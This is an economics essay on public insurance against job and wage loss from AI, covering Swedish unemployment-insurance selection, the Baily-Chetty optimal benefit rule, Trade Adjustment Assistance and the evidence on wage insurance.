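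Dixit and the supporters of compulsory insurance can therefore both be right. In this example, a government with no more information than the insurers can't improve on the two-policy market for both groups. Its scheme can be an improvement only for someone who doesn't yet know which group they belong to. A school-leaver might vote for the pool out of self-interest, while a plumber of 45 who feels safe from AI would be voting to subsidise other people. As a government waits, workers learn more about their own risk, so the same law increasingly redistributes money instead of insuring people.

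The pool's advantage is also small, at 1.1 over the simpler market and 0.5 over the two-policy one. Moral hazard could eliminate it. If full cover raised safe workers' chance of a loss from 2% to about 3.8%, the pool would be no better than the two-policy market, and at 5.6% it would be no better than the simpler one.

### Sweden's voluntary scheme

Nearly every country makes unemployment insurance compulsory, so researchers rarely get to see who would choose it. Sweden is an exception. From 2002 to 2006, all workers there were entitled to a basic benefit of 320 kronor a day, just under a fifth of the median wage. For a monthly premium, they could instead get 80% of their previous earnings, up to a cap. *Risk-based Selection in Unemployment Insurance* (Landais, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020) matched the choices of the whole Swedish workforce to official unemployment records.

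About 86% of workers bought the extra cover. In the following year, they spent 2.3 times as many days unemployed as those who hadn't bought it. To separate adverse selection from moral hazard in that difference, Landais and colleagues predicted each worker's risk from factors that workers hardly control, such as the employer's record of layoffs and the Swedish rule that the last people hired are laid off first. Selection explained 25–30% of the difference, and moral hazard the rest.

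They could check this because a new government raised the premium in January 2007, from about 100 kronor a month to about 320. The share of workers with extra cover fell from 86% to 78%. In 2008, those who had dropped out spent 22% more days unemployed than those who had never bought cover. Both groups were entitled to the same basic benefit, so differences in benefit could not explain the gap.

So workers do use private knowledge when they choose unemployment insurance, but Landais and colleagues conclude that this doesn't justify forcing everyone to have the generous version. Before 2007, the extra cover cost 720 kronor a year after tax relief, and people who turned it down presumably valued it at less than that. Covering them would have cost 1,712 kronor each. Of that, 686 reflects their existing risk of unemployment, and the other 1,026 arises because, by these estimates, better cover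 would nearly double the time they spent unemployed. In the two-group example, the same proportional increase would remove almost all of the compulsory pool's advantage over the two-policy market.

A subsidy does better. Landais and colleagues put the efficient price at about 2,022 kronor a year, at which 83% of workers would buy cover. The old premium covered only 31% of the average extra cost, which implies an average cost of roughly 2,300 kronor and an efficient subsidy of about 13%. The old, larger subsidy could still be justified on grounds of fairness if society values a krona for buyers 29% more than a krona for non-buyers. These figures rest on a straight line between only two observed prices, 720 and 4,116 kronor, so the true efficient price could be well above or below 2,022.

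Sweden kept its basic benefit compulsory throughout, so the study is evidence about topping up a compulsory minimum, not abolishing one. The people who declined the extra cover may also have made a mistake. It cost 720 kronor, which was close to the fair price for their existing risk, and a cautious person who understood the offer would normally have accepted. Landais and colleagues think such mistakes would have to be large to change their conclusion.

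A more important omission for AI is the value of insurance to people who don't yet know their risk. Swedish workers chose their cover when they already knew their employer and their place in the queue for layoffs. Their willingness to pay therefore excludes what they would have paid earlier to insure against ending up in a risky job. Landais and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that it matters most for risks that many people share. If a worker turns down AI cover after seeing which occupations are safe, we learn little about whether they would have wanted it ten years earlier.

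The rules for joining may matter as much as the price. Khomenko, in *Private Information and Design of Unemployment Insurance*, found that Swedes were especially likely to become unemployed after exactly twelve months of membership, the minimum for the higher benefit. Some evidently saw the layoff coming and joined in time. In Khomenko's model, making the cover compulsory reduces its net value to workers by 49%. Letting people join only at fixed dates and committing them for 18 months increases it by 95%, because they can no longer wait to join until they expect a layoff. The data include only people who have ever claimed unemployment benefit, and the main analysis leaves out moral hazard, so the percentages are less reliable than the ranking of the policies. *Identifying Risk-based Selection in Social Insurance* (2022) found selection in Denmark too, where people who sign up for voluntary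 unemployment insurance later have more unemployment.

The Swedish results favour insuring workers against income loss from AI through a modest compulsory minimum, with a subsidised top-up that they can join only at set times. If workers could join the top-up at any time, many would wait until their manager started testing a system that could do their job.

### Money that insurers can't reach

Compulsory membership does nothing about losses that arrive together. If every member claims at once, a public fund that relies on premiums runs out as quickly as a private one. A government has three other powers that help with such losses.

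| Power | What it helps with | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Taxing those who gain | Workers who all lose together; gains that go to firms not yet founded | Owners may build less, or may be in another country |
| Borrowing | A fall in income that ends | A fall that lasts |
| Passing laws after the event | Inventions that no contract could have named | Weaker reasons to avoid the loss |

In the earlier example, where all workers lose 60 a year at once, an insurer had to hold 705 of mostly idle capital per worker. A government can leave that capital in its current use and levy a tax when the loss occurs. If there are as many owners as workers and each owner gains 120, taxing half of that gain would restore every worker's old income, provided owners built as much AI as before.

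Taxes also reach winners whose shares nobody could have bought in advance. In the stock-market example, the value of existing firms fell from 100 to 80, while firms that nobody had yet founded came to be worth 70. An investor could have bought shares only in the existing firms, but a tax on profits applies to both groups, which are worth 150 together.

AI owners may avoid the tax by being in another country. If an American company's software replaces call-centre staff in the Philippines, the Philippine government loses the tax on their wages and may have little claim on the company's profits. The governments with the most displaced workers to support may therefore have few AI owners they can tax.

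Borrowing lets a government spread the cost of a bad period over many years and share it with people who have not started work yet. Suppose every worker's wage falls from 100 to 40 for a single year. At 5% interest, the government can borrow the missing 60 and pay 3 a year per worker from then on. If wages stay at 40 for 20 years, the same approach costs 37 a year per worker, which is nearly the whole wage. The government can afford that much debt only if other people's incomes have grown enough to pay for it, so it would still have to tax the winners.

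If nobody gains from AI, a government can spread the loss between workers and owners but cannot insure the country against it. If a worker's income fell to 40 and an owner's stayed at 100, the pair's output would be 140, and even an equal split would leave each with 70. Most forecasts of mass displacement assume that AI raises output, but a badly managed transition could lower it for a time, while displaced workers sit idle and firms learn to use the technology.

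Governments also don't need to describe an invention before it exists. A parliament can vote today to help bookkeepers who had no way to insure against language models in 2015. *Public Insurance Provision and Non-Market Failures* (Leonard and Zeckhauser, 1983) repeats the common observation that only a government can insure a risk of unknown size, because only a government can collect the premiums afterwards.

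They also warn that people take less care to limit losses when the government waits until afterwards to count the cost. Their example is the Price-Anderson Act, under which the US government accepted liability for nuclear accident damage above $600 million without charging for it. This gave power companies an extra reason to build reactors, and nobody learned from insurers' prices how dangerous the reactors were. Similarly, if the government promises to cover the cost of displacement, however large, firms have no reason to consider that cost when they replace staff with AI.

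### Rescue and effort

Suppose workers in the two-group example can move from the risky group to the safe one by retraining or choosing a different occupation. Under the compulsory pool, both groups consume 93.4, so nobody has a reason to move. If nobody does, everyone faces the 20% risk and the premium rises to 12, leaving them all with 88. In the two-policy market, risky workers also get 88, but safe ones get the equivalent of 98.3. Anyone who can move for less than about 10 will do so and be better off than in the pool, and nobody will be worse off.

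Netzer and Scheuer (2010) prove a general version of this in *Competitive Markets without Commitment*. The government in their model is benevolent but can't commit to a policy. It would like to announce partial cover, so that people have a reason to be careful. But once people have made their choices, partial cover can no longer influence them, so the government insures everyone fully. People foresee this, so they make no effort.

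Competing insurers can't commit to their contracts either, but by the time they can rewrite them, they can no longer tell careful customers from careless ones. They have to keep cover low on the cheaper policies so that careless customers won't want them, which gives customers a reason to stay careful. Adverse selection, the usual argument for public insurance, therefore makes the market work better here.

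The result depends on the assumption that workers can reduce their risk through effort. Few people choosing a career in 2015 could have predicted which occupations language models would affect, and if AI eventually does most work, there will be no safe group to join. But when workers can see the danger and still have time to move, public support does weaken their incentive to do so. A law that sets the benefit well below the old wage would restore some of that incentive, but only if people believe the government will stick to it when many voters have lost income.

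### What public cover displaces

Some government protection replaces protection people would have arranged themselves. Leonard and Zeckhauser give the example of social insurance against poverty in old age, which may lead people to save less.

Suppose a worker who earns 100 a year saves 50 to get through six months of unemployment. If the state promises to pay 25 in that case, the worker can save only 25 and spend as much while unemployed as before. The government's 25 has only let the worker spend some savings earlier. Families may respond similarly. Hendren found that people are more likely to start work when their spouse's job is in danger, and some of them presumably wouldn't if the state replaced the wage. If private help falls by 0.4 for each unit of benefit, the household is only 0.6 better off, while taxpayers still pay the full unit.

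Public programmes can also displace private insurers. Landais and colleagues suggest that private unemployment insurance may be missing almost everywhere because public insurance exists. Once the state provides basic cover, a company can sell only a top-up, and the people most eager to buy one are the most likely to claim. If so, the absence of a private market is partly a result of public insurance, which makes it weaker evidence that the government needs to provide more.

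The objection that public insurance displaces private protection is much weaker for a lasting fall in pay. Households can't save enough to cover twenty years of lower wages, relatives are unlikely to help for that long, and hardly any public programmes exist that could have driven insurers away. Public cover therefore displaces more private protection in the first few months without work than in the years of lower pay that follow, yet most governments insure those first months.

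### Capture and broken promises

Leonard and Zeckhauser argue that public insurance tends to drift away from the people it was meant for. American farm price supports began as help for farmers in unusually bad years and became a permanent way of raising farm incomes. Trade protection could count as insurance against changes in technology, but the workers who obtained it included steel and car workers, who earned more than most of the working class. Staff who administer a programme also lobby to keep it. Politicians are tempted to understate the risks they take on, because the benefits come at once and the costs usually come after they have left office.

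An AI programme would be open to the same pressures. A profession with a strong association could win compensation for its members long before unhired graduates got much help, even though the clearest effects so far are on the young. These are reasons to expect a real programme to do worse than the ideal one in economists' models. But Leonard and Zeckhauser give examples without estimating the average damage, so they don't show that the damage outweighs the benefit.

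A government can also change the terms of its insurance. After the opposition unexpectedly won an election in Sweden, the government tripled the premium within months and scrapped the tax relief. Workers who had planned on cheap cover had no contract to enforce. Private insurers can withdraw too, as some did from the British redundancy market during the pandemic, but those insurers generally still owed existing customers what they had promised.

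Cover against AI is especially vulnerable to cancellation by a later government, because its main advantage over one-year policies is that it should last for decades. Suppose the worker with a 10% chance of falling from 100 to 40 pays a public fund 6 a year for full cover. If the fund is certain to pay, the worker has 94 whatever happens. If there is a 50% chance that a later government will cancel the benefit when it is due, the scheme is worth the same to the worker as a certain income of 86.4. Having no insurance is worth more, the equivalent of a certain 87. The worker should be willing to join only if the chance that the government will pay is at least 54%.

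## Calculating how generous the benefit should be

A government that decides to insure displaced workers has to choose a replacement rate, which is the benefit as a share of the lost wage. Economists usually start from a rule that Martin Baily proposed in 1978, which is to raise the benefit until the extra value of a dollar to the unemployed equals the extra cost of the longer unemployment the benefit causes. Chetty (2006), in *A general formula for the optimal level of social insurance*, showed that this rule holds much more widely than Baily's simple model suggested.

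### The Baily-Chetty rule

In this example, 95 of 100 workers have a job at any time and 5 do not. The wage is 100, and a tax on those with jobs funds a benefit of 40 for those without. The government then raises the benefit by 1.

1. Five unemployed people each receive 1 more, which costs 5.
2. The benefit has risen by 2.5%. If each 1% lengthens unemployment by 0.34%, people spend 0.85% more time out of work, which costs another 1.7 in benefits.
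3. People pay no tax during that extra time, which costs about 0.1.

Workers therefore pay 6.8 to give the unemployed 5, or $1.36 for each extra dollar. The increase is worthwhile only if a dollar is worth at least 1.36 times as much to someone without a job as to someone with one.

This calculation leaves out what the unemployed gain or lose by searching a little less. They were already searching as hard as they thought worthwhile, so a small change hardly matters to them, but it does matter to the people who pay the tax.

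In symbols, the best benefit satisfies

[u′(cᵤ) − u′(cₑ)] / u′(cₑ) = ε / e.

Here cₑ is consumption in work, cᵤ is consumption out of work, and u′ is the value of an extra dollar at a given level of consumption. On the right, ε is the elasticity of unemployment, the percentage by which time out of work rises when the benefit rises by 1%, and e is the share of time people spend in work. In the example, ε/e is 0.34/0.95, or 0.36.

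Nobody can observe the value of a dollar directly, so economists usually replace the left-hand side with an approximation:

γ × Δc/c = ε / e,

where γ is relative risk aversion and Δc/c is the proportional fall in consumption at job loss. If risk aversion is 2 and consumption falls by 15%, an extra dollar is worth about 30% more to the unemployed. The exact figure is 38%, so the approximation favours lower benefits. Chetty calculates that it sometimes makes the best benefit look more than 30% lower than it is.

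Savings, loans and a partner's wages don't appear in the rule, because they already affect how far consumption falls. But Chetty assumes that the benefit changes neither wages nor the number of jobs, and that one person's search doesn't affect anyone else's chances of finding a job. AI could make both assumptions wrong.

### How far consumption falls

*The Consumption Smoothing Benefits of Unemployment Insurance* (Gruber, 1994) provides the standard estimate of the fall in consumption. It matched American households' food spending between 1968 and 1987 to the benefits available in each state. Food spending fell by 7% on average when people became unemployed, and would have fallen more than three times as much without benefits.

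The published version of Gruber's estimate gives the fall in consumption as 0.222 − 0.265r, where r is the replacement rate. Consumption falls by 22% with no benefit, by 9% when the benefit is half the wage, and not at all when it is 84% of the wage. Raising the replacement rate by ten percentage points reduces the fall by less than three points because, as Chetty and Finkelstein explain, households respond by saving less beforehand or relying less on a partner's earnings. The estimate is imprecise, and the true reduction from a ten-point increase could be anywhere from 0.8 to 4.8 points.

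Households that fear a job loss cut their spending before it happens, so comparing spending just before and after the loss understates the fall. Hendren corrects for this and raises the usual estimate from 7–10% to 8–13%.

### How much longer people stay unemployed

Economists long took the elasticity of unemployment duration with respect to benefit levels to be about 0.5. *Disemployment Effects of Unemployment Insurance* (Cohen and Ganong, 2025) reviewed 57 studies and found that statistically significant results were at least eight times more likely to be published than others. After correcting for this bias, it estimated an elasticity of 0.34 for the United States. At that elasticity, someone who would have claimed for 20 weeks claims for about five days longer if the benefit rises by 10%.

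The elasticity is larger where benefits are more generous. Cohen and Ganong predict 0.29 for Florida, where benefits replace a third of the wage, and 0.52 for France, where they replace about two thirds. On average, the elasticity is 0.039 higher for each additional ten percentage points of the wage that benefits replace. This pattern comes from comparing studies of different places, so differences other than benefit levels may explain part of it.

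Some of the extra time out of work is also desirable. Chetty and Finkelstein describe an Austrian rule that gave workers two months' pay as a lump sum if they had been in the job long enough. Those who just qualified stayed unemployed about ten days longer than those who just missed out. They kept the money however soon they found work, so it gave them no reason to stay unemployed, but it let them afford a longer search. Many people need that help, since the median American who loses a job has less than $200 in readily available savings.

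Chetty used this effect to write a second version of the rule, which needs no estimate of risk aversion. With an elasticity of 0.34, raising the benefit is worthwhile if at least 26% of the extra time out of work would also have occurred if people had received the same money unconditionally. Chetty's American estimates implied that a benefit of about half the wage was slightly too low.

### The answer for ordinary unemployment

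Cohen and Ganong's estimates imply an elasticity of about 0.17 + 0.39r. With risk aversion of 2, the rule becomes

2 × (0.222 − 0.265r) = (0.17 + 0.39r) / 0.95,

which gives a replacement rate of 28%, the figure that Cohen and Ganong report. With risk aversion of 4, the same equation gives 48%. The actual American average is 43.5%, so existing benefits are too generous if risk aversion is 2 and slightly too low if it is 4.

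Other reasonable choices change the answer almost as much:

| Inputs | Best rate, risk aversion 2 | Best rate, risk aversion 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of 0.5 whatever the benefit | 0% | 34% |
| Elasticity of 0.34 whatever the benefit | 16% | 50% |
| Elasticity that rises with the benefit | 28% | 48% |
| As in the third row, with a larger fall in consumption to allow for earlier cuts | 35% | 54% |
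| As in the third row, with the exact value of a dollar | 35% | 53% |

Gruber calculated an optimal benefit of 2% when risk aversion was 2 and as much as 50% when it was 4. Readers therefore need to know what risk aversion was assumed to interpret any single "optimal" benefit.

Chetty and Finkelstein describe a reason to use the higher value of risk aversion for short spells of unemployment. Suppose a household spends half its income on housing and has to reduce total spending by 10%. It won't move house because of a few months without work, so it cuts everything else by 20%, which hurts more than an even cut would. Risk aversion for such losses could be as high as 4. After a large and permanent loss, the household would move somewhere cheaper, and risk aversion could be closer to 1.

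Hendren's 60% markup also favours a higher benefit. Workers with a risk aversion of 2 would pay that markup for cover on top of existing benefits, while the unemployment that a higher benefit causes adds only about 36% to its cost.

### Changing the inputs for AI

Most of these estimates describe ordinary unemployment, which often ends within months in a similar job. The easiest mistake at this step is to apply them to people whose occupation has disappeared. Chetty warns that researchers must estimate each input in the setting where they apply it, and nobody has yet done so for displacement by AI. The figures below illustrate how the answer could change and are not recommendations.

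| Illustration | Best rate, risk aversion 2 | Best rate, risk aversion 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary unemployment | 28% | 48% |
| Consumption falls by 10 points more | 49% | 75% |
| The same, and the next job pays 15% less | 46% | 72% |
| One worker in five is unemployed, instead of one in twenty | 23% | 44% |
| 40% of the effect of searching harder comes at other job seekers' expense | 43% | 60% |

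Workers who expect lower pay for the rest of their careers will cut spending more as soon as they lose the job than workers who expect their pay to recover. On the earlier estimate of how households respond to permanent losses, a 15% fall in income reduces spending by about 10%. Adding these ten percentage points to the fall in consumption raises the best benefit to 49% or 75%.

That answer could be lower because the benefit depends on the old wage. When the next job pays less, the benefit is closer to the new wage, so workers have less reason to take the job. For someone whose pay will fall from 100 to 40, a benefit of 49 would exceed the new wage. The third row allows for this by measuring the benefit against the new wage when calculating the elasticity. Risk aversion may also be lower for permanent losses, which would reduce the answer too. If it is 1, the second row's answer is only 21%,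 so a government that used 4 for ordinary layoffs and 1 for displacement would pay displaced workers less, even though they lose more.

Even a higher benefit leaves most of the loss uncovered, because payments stop when the worker takes a lower-paid job. For lasting losses, Chetty and Finkelstein suggest looking at wage insurance.

If displaced workers take longer to find jobs and one worker in five is out of work, each person in work supports more claimants, which by itself slightly lowers the best benefit rate. In practice, the unemployed would probably cut their consumption further as their savings ran out, which would push the best rate back up.

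The case for paying benefits for longer is stronger. Suppose an ordinary unemployed worker has a 5% chance of finding a job each week. About 26% will still be unemployed after 26 weeks, when benefits end in most American states. If displaced workers have a 2.5% chance, 52% will still be unemployed at that point. Their benefits would have to last about 53 weeks for only 26% of them to be unemployed when payments end.

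We can't use the rule to judge whether that extension is worth its cost, because Chetty assumes a constant benefit that lasts as long as unemployment does. Cohen and Ganong estimate that extending the maximum duration of American benefits by 10% lengthens claims by 2.3%. They predict that a 10% extension in France, where benefits can last two years, would lengthen claims by 8%, but much of that difference comes from studies of one unusually long Norwegian scheme.

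The Baily-Chetty rule sets the benefit too low when jobs are scarce. If ten people apply for one job and one of them gives up, somebody else gets it. The person who gave up stays unemployed for longer, and the rule counts that whole delay as a cost, even though total unemployment doesn't change.

In *A Macroeconomic Approach to Optimal Unemployment Insurance*, Landais, Michaillat and Saez (2018) add a correction for this. The correction depends on how much less a benefit raises unemployment across the whole labour market than it does for one worker, and on whether the economy would gain from having more vacancies per job seeker. They estimate that the best replacement rate is 33% in booms and 50% in slumps.

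Their evidence includes a French experiment that gave young, educated job seekers help with their search. Those who got help were 5.7 percentage points more likely to find a job than others in the same area. But the others were 2.1 points less likely to find one than similar people in areas without the programme, so nearly 40% of the apparent gain came from the others doing worse. The last row of the table applies a similar share to benefits. It counts only the saving to taxpayers and leaves out the gain to the other job seekers, so it probably understates the best rate.

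Other studies disagree about how large this effect is. When Missouri suddenly cut benefits by 16 weeks in 2011, unemployment fell by about as much as individual workers' responses predicted, which suggests that people who found work were not simply taking jobs from other job seekers. Cohen and Ganong also find no systematic difference between the effect on one worker and the effect on a whole market, although only five of their studies measure the latter. Landais and colleagues cite estimates that extending American benefits from 26 to 99 weeks would raise a 5% unemployment rate by 4.1 percentage points, by 1.1, or by almost nothing. The Institute for New Economic Thinking article *Unemployment Insurance Extension During Great Recession Did Not Destroy Jobs* supports the lower estimates.

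AI could create this kind of job shortage in one occupation while other employers still struggle to hire. Displaced translators who search harder for translation work may only take jobs from one another, but a translator who fills a hospital vacancy adds to total employment. A national unemployment rate of 4% would hide the shortage of translation jobs, and raising benefits in response to that shortage could make moving to other work less attractive.

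If searching can't lead to a job, a higher benefit causes no extra unemployment. The right-hand side of the rule is then zero, and Gruber's equation gives a benefit of 84% at any level of risk aversion. But the equation no longer describes the problem in this case, so the 84% figure doesn't support very generous insurance.

The rule assumes that people move between work and unemployment, and that taxes on those in work pay for the benefit. When 5% are unemployed, an 84% benefit costs each worker 4.4% of the wage. When half have no job, it costs 84%, so people in work end up with far less than people on benefits. The money would then have to come from AI owners or other taxpayers, and the rule doesn't determine how much they should give.

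### Delayed changes of occupation

The main objection to a generous benefit is that it may encourage people to wait for jobs that aren't coming back. A bookkeeper who spends a year looking for bookkeeping work could have spent it training for something else. The benefit makes waiting more affordable, especially if the amount depends on the wage from the old occupation.

The evidence that benefits lengthen unemployment supports this objection. Many studies also found that the number of people leaving unemployment jumps just before benefits end, as if they had been delaying. But Chetty and Finkelstein report that in Austria, most of this jump came from people leaving the benefit system without a job, and the number starting work rose much less.

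In a survey of more than 6,000 unemployed people in New Jersey, which Landais and colleagues cite, the wages people demanded were unrelated to the size of their benefits. This is evidence against the idea that benefits make people hold out for their old pay. The Missouri cut did not change what people earned in their next job, and longer benefits in Austria had no effect on later wages. These results suggest that waiting does not cause long-term harm, but also that benefits do not help people find better-paid work.

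These studies are weaker evidence about AI, because most of the people in them could still look for work in their old occupation. Waiting for that work can be sensible when it exists. Among displaced manufacturing workers in Pennsylvania, those who returned to their old industry lost about half as much pay as those who left manufacturing. When the occupation has disappeared, searching for work in it achieves nothing, and a worker may take months to find out whether it has.

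Even a small effect on later pay would matter. Suppose the government raises a benefit from 28% to 38% of an annual wage of 100 for six months, which costs 5. If the resulting delay lowers the worker's pay by 1% for the next 20 years, the lost pay has a present value of 12.5 at a 5% discount rate. At a 30% tax rate, the government loses another 3.7 in tax revenue, which the Baily-Chetty rule leaves out. If the money instead pays for training that raises later pay by 1%, the government gets 3.7 back. To tell these cases apart, a study would have to measure later wages to within about 1% and follow people who can no longer find work in their old occupation.

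## Choosing who is covered and what is paid

A government can support only workers displaced by AI, or everyone who is displaced. It also has to choose the form of support, such as extended unemployment benefits, funding for retraining, or a wage top-up for workers who take lower-paid jobs. These measures suit displaced workers who eventually find other work, as most would if AI had a small effect or caused a hard transition.

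### Proving that AI caused a layoff

A government that pays only workers displaced by AI has to decide whether AI caused each layoff, as a private insurer would. That depends on how many people the firm would have kept without AI, which nobody can observe. Suppose a translation agency lays off ten people after losing a big client. The client may have left because it now translates its own documents with AI. If so, AI caused some of the layoffs even if the agency has never used AI.

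Officials can't simply ask employers whether AI caused a layoff. Employers will tend to blame AI if that gets their departing staff extra money, and to blame the economy if the government charges firms for each AI layoff.

GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* counts six bills introduced in Congress between March 2025 and March 2026 that aim to assess or address AI's effects on work, and questions whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI. One of the bills, the U.S. Senate's *AI Workforce PREPARE Act*, would gather information from federal surveys, voluntary industry reports, and the notices that employers must file before mass layoffs. Such data could improve estimates of how many jobs AI eliminates. But an official who knows that AI caused 30% of a city's layoffs still doesn't know which applicants lost their jobs to AI and therefore qualify for payment.

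Even a fairly accurate test of whether AI displaced a worker would make many mistakes. Suppose AI is responsible for 300 of 1,000 displacements, and officials judge 80% of cases correctly, whether or not AI was the cause. They approve 240 of the 300 workers displaced by AI and turn away 60. They also approve 140 of the other 700, so about 37% of the people they pay don't qualify.

### Sixty years of Trade Adjustment Assistance

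From 1962 to 2022, the United States ran a targeted programme, Trade Adjustment Assistance, for workers who lost their jobs to foreign competition. It paid for retraining and extended workers' unemployment benefits while they trained. Workers or their representatives had to petition the government, and in the modern programme an investigator at the Department of Labor decided whether trade had caused the layoffs at their plant.

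Imports leave customs records, so they are easier to trace than AI. But even for trade, Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024) note in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* that investigators needed considerable discretion to separate its effects from those of automation at the same firm. Some investigators were much more likely than others to approve petitions from the same industry.

Approval also depended on who was in power. According to Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026), officials approved none of the 26 applications filed in the programme's first six years. Congress loosened the rules in 1974, and 1.3 million workers qualified between 1975 and 1981. The approval rate fell from 81% in 1980 to below 15% in 1981 and 1982, under the Reagan administration. Many workers stopped applying, perhaps because they thought the programme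 had ended.

Trade Adjustment Assistance did not reach most of the workers it was meant to help. Economists estimate that competition from China eliminated as many as 2 million US jobs in the early to mid-2000s. From 2004 to 2006, the programme covered only about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year started training. Even workers who qualified often waited months or years for help.

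Hyman and colleagues report that the programme spent $9.2 billion on 341,311 workers between 2009 and 2022, or about $27,000 each. Annual spending stayed below $1 billion because so few workers entered the programme, not because it spent little on each one.

Researchers disagree about how much Trade Adjustment Assistance helped the workers who took part. The best-known evaluation, a 2012 study by the research firm Mathematica, compared participants with other unemployed workers. After four years, participants had almost caught up in employment and pay, but they had not made up for the earnings they lost while training. Mathematica estimated the net cost to society at $53,802 per participant.

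Hyman (2018) reached the opposite conclusion by comparing similar groups of workers whose applications happened to go to more or less lenient investigators. The difference in the groups' later earnings is probably due to the programme. Workers who retrained gave up about $10,000 in income while they studied and then earned about $50,000 more over ten years.

Hyman's estimate is more convincing than Mathematica's. People who seek help may have worse prospects than people who don't, so a difference in their outcomes may not be an effect of the programme. Mathematica also followed workers for only four years, which was too short to show the full return on training and included the Great Recession. But the gains Hyman found faded over time, except in states where training lasted longer. They also may not have come entirely from new skills. Meyers and Besanko report in *Adjusting to Automation*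 that only 37% of trainees found work in the occupation they had trained for, and Hyman found that participants were more likely to move to industries and places with better opportunities.

### Whether the cause should matter

The record of assistance for workers displaced by trade shows the drawbacks of targeting. Supporters of targeting can reply that it helps win political acceptance. People who can't protect themselves from a technology may want to block it, and compensation could change their minds.

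Equitable Growth describes several studies of this effect. In the 2004 election, the president's party lost more votes from job losses due to foreign competition than from other job losses, especially in areas where officials had refused more applications for assistance. Counties with more successful applications later filed fewer requests for tariffs. Support for Donald Trump in 2016 was also slightly lower where approval rates were higher. These patterns suggest that compensation can reduce opposition to a policy, but that refusing applicants can increase it. A programme for workers displaced by AI that rejected most applicants might do more political harm than having no programme.

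Another argument for targeting is that the firms and investors who gain from AI should pay for the harm it causes. That is a reason to tax them, but it doesn't require the government to limit payments to workers displaced by AI. The government could tax AI companies and use the money to support all displaced workers.

The government could also charge employers for all layoffs. American employers already pay more into unemployment insurance if they lay off more people. But AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* notes that states often cap the increase, so firms with many layoffs may not pay the full cost. Raising the cap would make firms consider that cost, and no one would have to decide whether AI was responsible. It would do nothing about firms that shrink by hiring fewer people, and it might make employers more reluctant to hire, since they could later be charged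 for laying off the people they take on.

The cause of a layoff matters less to a worker than how far their income falls and for how long. Equitable Growth argues that it would be perverse to give a well-paid worker displaced by AI much more help than a low-paid worker who lost their job for another reason. It recommends a higher minimum level of support for all displaced workers, with extra help for those who suffer unusual harm from AI.

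A general programme costs more, though. If the government has $3 million to spend on the 1,000 displaced workers in the earlier example, it can pay each of them $3,000. With a perfect test for AI displacement, it could pay $10,000 to each of the 300 displaced by AI. With the actual test, which is right 80% of the time, it can pay about $7,900 to each of the 380 people it approves, but 60 workers displaced by AI get nothing. Targeting may still be worthwhile if workers displaced by AI lose far more than others. If the losses are similar, targeting mostly gives large payments to some people and nothing to others in the same position.

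Officials can check facts that predict a large loss better than the cause of the layoff does, such as how long a worker held the old job, whether employment in the occupation is falling nationally, and how much the next job pays. Equitable Growth suggests that workers in high-risk occupations could qualify automatically when they lose their jobs. This would save time, but the government would have to keep the list up to date, and every profession would have a reason to lobby for a place on it.

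### Gaps in unemployment insurance

Unemployment insurance already covers job loss whatever the reason, but it misses many people. Almost 75% of potentially eligible unemployed Americans didn't apply for it, according to 2022 figures in Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*. Some were confused about the rules, and others were put off by the complicated application. Many gig workers, who take short jobs through apps, don't qualify.

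The programme also excludes most graduates who have never had a job, because entitlement depends on past earnings, so it does not cover many of the young people whom firms in exposed fields are no longer hiring.

These gaps are hard to fix during a crisis. In the pandemic, new claims rose from 211,000 a week to 6.6 million, nearly ten times the previous record. According to *AI Is New. The Challenge of Mass Unemployment Isn't* (2026), by the workers' rights group NELP, it was by then too late for the sweeping reforms that earlier commissions had recommended. AI will probably displace workers more slowly than the lockdowns did, but a single new model could affect many firms at once.

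### How wage insurance works

The rules of a wage insurance scheme specify what share of the gap between the old and new wage it covers, the maximum payment, and how long payments last.

From 2009, Trade Adjustment Assistance included wage insurance for workers aged 50 or older who earned no more than $50,000 in their new job. It paid up to half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years, with a total limit of $10,000 for most of the programme's life. Someone who moved from a $50,000 job to a $40,000 one could therefore receive $5,000 a year.

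| Old wage | New wage | Total payment over two years | Share of the two-year pay loss covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $45,000 | $5,000 | 50% |
| $50,000 | $40,000 | $10,000 | 50% |
| $50,000 | $30,000 | $10,000 | 25% |
| $80,000 | $50,000 | $10,000 | 17% |
| $80,000 | $55,000 | $0 | 0% |

Insurance should cover the largest losses most, but these limits leave them with the least cover. The limits mattered less in practice than the table suggests, since 85% of recipients never reached the maximum. But many office workers displaced by AI would have higher wages than the factory workers who used the scheme, so more of them would reach the limits.

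Two years is also short compared with how long the loss lasts. The worker in the earlier example earned 100 a year, spent six months unemployed and then earned 10% less for the rest of a 20-year career. The lower pay cost the worker 126. American wage insurance would pay 5 a year for two years, a total of 10, or about 8% of that loss. Together with unemployment benefits of 25, it would replace a fifth of the total loss of 176.

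A more generous design could ignore small pay cuts and cover large ones for longer. For example, it might pay half of any loss beyond the first 10% of the old wage, for ten years. A worker whose pay fell from $50,000 to $45,000 would get nothing. One whose pay fell to $30,000 would get $7,500 a year, worth about $58,000 in total at a 5% discount rate, instead of $10,000.

The disadvantage is that workers would gain little from a pay rise during those ten years. At the tax rates that Hyman and colleagues use, someone who earned an extra dollar would pay 27 cents in tax and lose 50 cents of subsidy. Because the subsidy is itself taxed, they would keep about 33 cents. Employers could also more easily avoid giving rises.

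### The evidence on wage insurance

Wage insurance encourages unemployed workers to find a job sooner. It makes each job offer worth more, which gives them more reason to search, and it makes a job that pays less than their old one easier to accept. But they may take poor jobs and be stuck in them when the payments stop.

Hyman and colleagues tested this by comparing workers who lost their jobs just before and just after turning 50. Both groups could get training and extended benefits, but only the older group could get wage insurance straight away. The study followed 76,500 workers from about 1,000 firms, mostly through official earnings records for 2007 to 2014.

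Disability benefits also become easier to get at 50, which leads some people to stop working, so the study made the same comparison among workers whose firms had applied for Trade Adjustment Assistance and been turned down. Two years after the layoff, among workers laid off from approved firms, employment was 8.8 percentage points higher for those just over 50 than for those just under 50. Among workers from rejected firms, it was 7.7 points lower. The estimated effect of wage insurance is the difference, about 16.5 points.

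Over the first two years, eligibility raised employment by 8 to 17 percentage points. The effect disappeared by the end of the fourth year, because most ineligible workers had also found jobs by then. Over the four years, eligible workers earned over $18,000 more in total, not counting the payments, than workers who just missed out, whose earnings averaged $68,630.

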